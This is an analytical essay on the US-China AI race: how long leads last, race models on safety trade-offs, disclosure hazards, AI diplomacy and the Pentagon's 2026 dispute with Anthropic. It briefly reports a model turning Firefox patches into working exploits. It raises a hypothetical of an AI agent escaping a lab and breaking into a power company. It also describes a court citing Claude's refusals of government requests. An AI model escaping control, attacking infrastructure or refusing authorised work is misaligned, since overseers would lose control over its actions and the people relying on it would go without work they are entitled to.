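For major weapons, shipyards and missile factories matter more than AI models. In 2024, the US Navy's first Constellation-class frigate was running about three years late, a delay several times longer than the American lead in AI. A rival can also watch a new missile's test flights and start work on defences years before it faces the missile in battle.

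A lead of a few months can matter a great deal in software, because an attacker can deploy a new cyber tool almost at once and the victim may not learn that it exists until after the attack. In October, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, a newer Zhipu model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could have used the exploits in the meantime.

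That experiment also shows the limits of a lead. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber, by Epoch AI's own estimate, and could still produce working exploits. An attacker often needs only a model that can find one unrepaired flaw, even if the defender has a better model. Cheaper models also allow more attempts. In AISI's network test, one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though a weaker model might fail every time.

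The leader may do best to use the months of its lead for defence. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. Their repairs still protect systems after the rival catches up, while a flaw kept secret for an attack can become useless at any time on any system whose owner finds and fixes it.

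### Four years as the only nuclear power

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed two cities with atomic bombs the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted 49 months, at least four times as long as the country's current lead in AI.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was surprisingly hard to use. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support, and that June Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin. Truman responded with an airlift of food and coal. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

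The United States could not dictate terms while it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Its monopoly may still have deterred Stalin from invading western Europe, though nobody can be sure.

Supporters of racing can object that bombs were slow to make in the 1940s, while software is almost free to copy. A country with superintelligence would still need leaders willing to threaten a rival that might respond with nuclear weapons. A later president might not hesitate as Truman did, so the history is better evidence about the limits of a small arsenal than about how a future government would behave.

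Being first also mattered less in the years that followed than having more weapons. By 1950 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, but it had about 300 weapons and the Soviet Union had about 5.

### Drones in Ukraine

The American armed forces began the 2020s with some of the world's most advanced drones, but Michael admitted that cheap drones in Ukraine caught them "flat-footed". He told the November conference that the United States had made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now had a stockpile of about 500,000. Ukraine expected to build 8 to 10 million in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. At that rate, Ukrainian factories would match the American stockpile in about three weeks.

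These figures need some care, since the first covers drones that Americans made and the second covers drones they hold. A stockpile also isn't directly comparable with a year's production. Most Ukrainian drones are small, and many last for only one flight, so a count is a poor measure of what each side could destroy. Still, a country that used drones as fast as Ukraine does would use up 500,000 very quickly.

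Adaptation mattered as much as numbers. When soldiers began to jam the radio links that steer drones, Russian units started flying drones steered through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Ukrainian manufacturers copied the idea and were making these drones in large numbers by 2025. Each side's new idea gave it an advantage only until the other side saw it at the front and built something similar. Michael said of the Ukrainians that "they invented what they actually needed because we didn't have it".

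This supports Ding's view that power comes from using a technology widely, though the test is imperfect because neither side began the war far ahead in AI. It also fits the view of a former defence official, who told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them into service faster and has better data from real operations. Michael doubted that his own department was very advanced in this respect. He said it relied less on AI to find targets than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work.

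### A lead that grows

The best reply is that past leads shrank because people did the research on both sides. If AI does more of that research, the lab with the best AI will progress faster than its rivals, which will make its AI better still. A small lead could then grow into the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects.

Suppose two labs are six months apart. The leader's AI doubles the speed of its research, while the follower's weaker AI makes research only one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader has done 24 months' worth of ordinary research and the follower 18, so the gap has grown from 6 months' worth of research to 12. But the leader did the last 12 months' worth in six months. The usual measure of a lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and by that measure the follower would still be six months behind. A government that watched only that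 number would miss that the research gap had doubled.

A steady lag in months is therefore weak evidence against a growing lead, and how quickly each lab's scores rise is better evidence. Using Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic was gaining about 18 points a year with its released models, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. Including an estimated score for Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's rate to 25. The apparent widening of the lead depends heavily on that one estimate. OpenAI was gaining only about 14 points a year, and if AI were already making the leaders' research much faster, OpenAI should have pulled ahead of Zhipu too.

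In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The lab with the most chips would probably benefit most, because it could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Labs already spend most of their computing on experiments.

Kimi K3 is a reason to doubt that a lead would grow. In July it matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. That skill directly speeds up research, so a follower with a model that good can accelerate too. The House committees' evidence also counts against a growing lead. AISI had called Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, yet about five months later a Chinese model apparently matched its ability to build exploits.

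The leading company could make catching up harder by keeping its best models for its own researchers, if it could afford to give up the sales. Its lead could then grow for months before outsiders had a model to test.

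## Do publicity and urgency provoke the other side?

A government that shows off its best AI may frighten its rivals into speeding up their own development, but hiding it leaves them guessing how far behind they are. People who write reports on military AI face a similar choice, because rivals can read those reports too.

### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Enmity, which is the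 same for all teams, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this example, two teams have full enmity and random capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety of 0.8, each wins half the time and wins without a disaster 40 per cent of the time. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins about 60 per cent of the time and wins without a disaster about 42 per cent of the time. Its rival has the same incentive to cut. Below 0.5, the extra danger outweighs the better chance of winning, so both teams stop there, and the risk of disaster is one half.

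Now suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader has 0.7 and the follower 0.5. The follower can drop all its precautions and score 0.5. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety down to about 0.2, the size of its lead, so the risk of disaster is about 80 per cent. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one-third, so on average the leader's safety is one-third and the risk is two-thirds.

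Publicity looks dangerous here because the comparison is with teams that know nothing at all. Governments know something about their own AI, so a more useful comparison is with teams that each know only their own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds and its safety one-third, so the risk is again two-thirds. In this example, publishing the capabilities makes no difference to the risk.

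Other starting assumptions give other answers. These are the risks of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

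In the second row, the teams can differ more in capability, so a team gains less by cutting corners and every risk is lower. Publicity raises the risk in this row. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When everything is public, the winner can be reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability. In the third row, losing matters half as much to the teams, and publicity lowers the risk.

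These results depend on the assumptions that safety always slows a team down, the team with the higher score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams never talk to each other. Two other assumptions matter more for anyone deciding whether to publish a report. In the model, information is always true, although claims of a gap between rivals often are not. The teams are also already racing, so we can't use the model to tell whether publicity would start a race between states that were not yet in one.

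### When disclosure lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is what they call decisiveness. If *m* is 1, luck matters a great deal, and a state with a lead of 0.2 wins only 55 per cent of the time. With the same lead, it wins 77 per cent of the time if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

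In the main case plotted, with enmity close to its maximum, making capabilities public is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing, but those who learn that they are close cut corners. When a small lead seldom decides the race, cutting corners gains close rivals little, so the drop in competition between distant rivals matters more.

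Most estimates put the United States and China only months apart in AI. By this model, people who think a lead of a few months could settle who rules the world have the most reason to keep quiet about how close the race is. But Aschenbrenner published 165 pages on it, and the US-China Commission announced its Manhattan Project proposal to the press. They could fairly answer that a democracy will not pay for a crash programme unless somebody makes the case in public, though that means accepting the danger in return for the money. Someone who agrees with Ding that power comes from spreading a technology widely can be much more relaxed about disclosure.

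States act according to how decisive they believe a race is, and that belief can change quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and taking more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that officials who believe hype about fast and certain progress may take risks for nothing. Their example, excitement about language models, is weaker now because the models have improved far more than most experts expected in 2023.

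Their historical cases are only suggestive. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up, but they could not check the boast, feared the worst and built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. Yet the United States learned the truth in 1961 and went on building missiles for years. Sputnik was a real and public Soviet achievement, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. They did hurry, and one rocket failed in December 1957, but it posed no danger to the rest of the world. South Africa, the researchers' example of secrecy preventing a race, built six nuclear bombs without setting one off. But the superpowers that disliked its government already had thousands, so they had no reason to race it.

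It is also uncertain whether a large gap calms the follower. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology. But when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result. If so, telling a very hostile follower that it is far behind could be as dangerous as telling it that it is close.

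### What a report can give away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The types he described include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a fact that was already available.

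Al-Qaeda provides an unusually clear example of the last kind. In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a programme but never produced a usable weapon.

A report on military AI can contain all three hazards. Details of which paint patterns make an American drone misidentify a tank as a lorry are data an enemy can use within a week. A new way of using AI agents against an air-defence network is an idea an enemy can copy. A warning that AI will decide the next war draws every reader's attention to the subject. If Aschenbrenner was right that China's leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI in 2024, they could have learned of it from sources including his own essay, which was free to read online.

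Any single essay probably has little effect on China, though. Al-Qaeda had no biologists who followed the subject, whereas China has thousands of AI researchers, and its officials were reading American AI strategies before they wrote their 2017 plan. An attention hazard is greatest for readers who would not otherwise have looked into the subject, so American warnings are more likely to alert a small state or an armed group than to alert Beijing.

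Analysts can also lose their sources by publishing what they find. The PLA procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Nobody outside China can say whether foreign attention was the reason, but the PLA would have a good reason to remove its notices if it saw foreigners quoting them.

### The case for publishing

The strongest argument for openness is that secrecy makes false claims about a rival's lead hard to refute. From 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no sign of missiles in the numbers newspapers were predicting. President Eisenhower did not want to reveal what the flights had shown, so he could not properly refute Kennedy's claims of a missile gap in the 1960 campaign.

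Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, corrected the false alarm about a Soviet missile lead in October 1961, when he said in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. The speech also exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the American lead. The public correction may therefore have helped to provoke the Cuban missile crisis, although Khrushchev also wanted to defend Cuba and would already have known how few missiles he had.

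Legislators also need public information, because they vote on programmes that few of them have time to study. Members of Congress can receive secret briefings, but the officials giving the briefings often work for the agency that wants the money, and outside experts can't point out any mistakes. Lovely could check the US-China Commission's claim about AGI only because the commission had published its report.

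Finally, states cannot agree on limits to things they refuse to discuss. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs, although it lowers the risk in some versions of their model. Even mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on threats of sabotage, would require each side to learn much about the other's projects.

Authors can reduce the danger without staying silent. They can share exploitable details privately with people who can fix the weaknesses, and state a forecast's conditions in the same sentence as the forecast, which makes them harder for journalists to omit. It also helps to say what the rival is not known to be doing. Telling Congress that the PLA wants Nvidia chips, but that there is little evidence of a state AGI project, is as informative as raising an alarm and gives Chinese planners less reason to think that Americans are preparing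 for such a project.

### How China has reacted

In August 2026 the US-China Commission published a report on how China gathers industrial data to train AI. Chinese factories and robots produce a great deal of data that nobody can copy from the internet, and the commission warned that this could give China an advantage. Its vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, wanted Congress to adopt a national data strategy. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the nationalist Shanghai news site Guancha, described the commission as hawkish and accused it of hype. In the headline, the commission is clamouring that China holds every advantage and that America must do the same. The tone is closer to mockery than alarm, and the article does not suggest that China should speed up in response.

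The commission's reputation did limit its access in China. Kuiken had led a delegation there in late July, the commission's first in seven years, and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he had asked for. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing sees the commission as a policy actor, not a neutral fact-finder. Its past reports had recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese technology, so Chinese officials saw little benefit in letting company executives speak to it frankly. If Simon is right, a report that combines findings with demands for action makes the next report less well informed. One article and one analyst are thin evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but this loss of access is easier to trace than any effect on Chinese weapons.

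Beijing has responded more visibly to American actions than to American rhetoric. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce. Two weeks before the ban, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but China took no comparable countermeasure in response.

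The controls have probably also made China keener to make its own chips. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The first fund dates from 2014, before most of the American controls, so the controls cannot have started the effort, but they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may have exaggerated, given how much Chinese companies had spent on the same family of chips in the third quarter.

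Reports can still provoke a rival through the policies they lead to, even if nobody in the rival's government reads them. Some of the controls began as recommendations. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, and by 2023 all three governments were restricting their export.

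On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Trump was worried about provoking China. He had reportedly put off tougher limits, and he told journalists that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving there. His officials still went ahead with part of the policy.

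### Washington and Beijing start talking

Xi still met Trump on 19 November. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. A fourth was expected in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Race talk and chip controls had not stopped the two governments from negotiating about AI. But both also wanted other things from the meetings, including a longer trade truce, so the meetings don't prove that the controls did no harm.

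The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis. Analysts considered these modest steps worthwhile because working groups can stop a dispute from growing.

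In Shenzhen the leaders went a little further, at least according to Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader aim without reference to military operations.

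Bessent gave more than one version, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out most of what armies use AI for. He also did not say what a person would have to do. If a general approved an attack on an airfield, and software then chose 200 targets and sent drones to hit them, either government could say it had kept its word because a human launched the operation. American policy already requires commanders to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, so Trump gave up very little. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 on something narrower, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put that agreement in writing.

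Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He supported the understanding but thought that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions people must make. He also complained that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios could give the September dialogue something specific to discuss.

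### The talks in Geneva

While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks had some momentum. A group of government experts had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

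Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that their proposal failed. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

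Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so a single objector can block a text. Russian complaints about procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the last session ended after four in the morning. Trump had reportedly accepted that humans must stay involved in major military actions, but two days later his diplomats were still resisting a treaty that could have included that principle.

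In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would barely restrict China. The definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off and that could learn beyond what their makers expected, which few generals would want. The ban would not cover armed drones that choose their own targets.

Campaigners for a treaty also face a dilemma over publicity. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), released in June, describes an arms race that is speeding up the spread of autonomous weapons. This gives diplomats a reason to hurry, but a defence minister could see it as a reason to buy the weapons. Horowitz's survey experiments suggest that it could also sway voters towards buying them. The Red Cross can hardly argue for rules without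 saying that the weapons exist, but it could do so without calling the situation a race.

Supporters of binding rules could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. They would avoid the veto, but the main producers of the weapons probably wouldn't join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Members of such a treaty can use it to shame countries that stay out, but they may want the weapons back when they feel threatened.

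### Competing within limits

Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs still needed to stay ahead. Rivals have reached understandings before while continuing to compete. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were building new missiles and backing opposite sides in Vietnam, yet they signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It required captains to keep clear of each other's ships and stop pretending to attack by aiming guns and missile launchers at them. The agreement worked fairly well, partly because a captain could see whether the other ship was complying.

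That same year both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The understanding reached in Shenzhen resembles the convention more than the first agreement, because an American officer who sees a Chinese missile arrive cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

*The IAEA Solution* examines another way to combine rivalry with restraint, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain only while it is better off doing so, and no outside power has to enforce it. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar bargain when they gave up the bomb in exchange for help with nuclear energy. The United States could in principle offer China chips or medical AI in exchange for limits on the most dangerous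 systems. But the Chinese government has watched American chip rules change several times in one year, so it has little reason to rely on such an offer. If Bessent is right about the H200 orders, they suggest that China is already unwilling to rely on one.

The security dilemma makes any such bargain harder, and *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that diplomacy cannot entirely remove the misunderstandings behind the dilemma. If the Pentagon builds a data centre in case China starts an AGI project, Chinese analysts may take it for the start of an American one. Telling each other what their largest military data centres were for would help the two governments only a little at first, because neither would believe everything it heard. Over several years, though, each could compare the other's statements with what its own satellites and spies found.

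In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could be harder to explain. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an attack, and the Americans might not yet know what had happened. For an incident channel to work, the two governments would have to agree beforehand that such an event obliges them to call, even if the caller has to admit that it has lost control of its own software.

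## Does national priority weaken safeguards?

An understanding with Beijing would cover only a small part of the Pentagon's use of AI. American officials decide how careful to be with the rest, and they have a reason to be less careful if they believe they are in a race. In January 2026 the defence secretary argued for speed in writing, and within weeks he was in open conflict with a supplier that wanted limits.

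### The order of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth set out the new approach in a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first", which meant redesigning its work around current AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. He chose seven projects to set the pace, each with a single leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. One would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

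Hegseth told his officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk, and his statement covers both software that drafts emails and software that helps choose targets. He is probably right about the emails, since a bad draft does little harm and going a year without the tool wastes a lot of time. A mistaken target can get people killed, so putting speed first is much harder to defend there. He also ordered officials to measure how quickly AI tools reached their users, how much people used them and what they added to missions, but he asked for no separate measure of how often the tools were wrong.

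Hegseth wanted to "eliminate blockers", and his list includes testing and certification. The wording could mean obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth dealt with "responsible AI" separately, although Defense One (2026) counted it among the blockers. He kept the term but redefined it to require models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

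He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract cannot forbid any use the law permits. The language does not authorise anything illegal, so its effect depends on how much the law already forbids, which the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). National security customers had looser terms than the public, and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But their terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not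 treat these restrictions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. The two it kept were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

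At a meeting with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the designation is for companies too dangerous to buy from and the Act is for companies whose products are essential to the country.

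Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government had never designated an American company this way, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, though it had taken similar action against foreign companies such as Huawei.

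The written justification came later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The armed forces could not easily stop using Claude, which was then the only model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. Two sources told CBS News that the military used it in the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order (*Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Commanders had 180 days to remove it and could ask for an exemption only if a critical mission had no alternative.

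The Air Force's July order to contractors, which it suspended about a month later, came from its research laboratory, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a memo that Breaking Defense obtained. The laboratory's deadline was earlier than the Pentagon's, and contractors who missed it risked losing all their Pentagon business, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

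The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept its access to Mythos. Its officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to repair flaws in the Pentagon's systems. This exception is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat". It does not prove that the designation was a sham, since a department can accept a risk for one valuable use and refuse it elsewhere.

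According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), by September the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). It is unclear whether that includes the NSA.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

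The government's case starts from the fact that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it does not intend sabotage.

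For example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their restrictions. Suppose dozens of drones and a few piloted aircraft attack a ship, and the captain wants software to fire at them without a person approving each shot. Somebody has to decide whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and the captain can't wait for Anthropic to answer.

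The Pentagon also said the restrictions were unnecessary because the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and its own policies restricted autonomous weapons. It offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Anthropic replied that the offer's legal wording would let the military ignore the limits. Michael told CBS News, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

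Amodei had a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets by itself, and a developer that has tested a model for months may well know more about its failures than the customer does. He also thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An American agency can lawfully buy some location data from commercial brokers. A team of analysts could use this data to follow a few hundred people, but with AI the agency might follow millions and combine their movements with all the other data on sale about them. If so, "any lawful use" permits surveillance that legislators never considered.

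Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This rebuts much of the accountability argument, because a company that declines a sale is not commanding anyone. The Pentagon could fairly reply that replacing a model during a war is slow and dangerous, so the offer was less generous than it sounded. Still, its objections are mainly reasons to buy a different model, and they do not explain why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

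### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation challenged in California. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested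 on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if anyone had consulted it first.

On 25 September, two of three appeal judges in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas said the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work it considered authorised. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*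 (2026) notes that the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
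| Effect | The government may not enforce its wider ban | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts |

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but they disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* concludes that, under the Washington ruling, ordinary training, safety guardrails and terms of use can count as "manipulation" if they might deny the government something it needs. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with nerve agents. The Pentagon is unlikely to blacklist a company for refusing such requests, but on this reading the choice would be largely its own.

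Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

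### Google and the other laboratories

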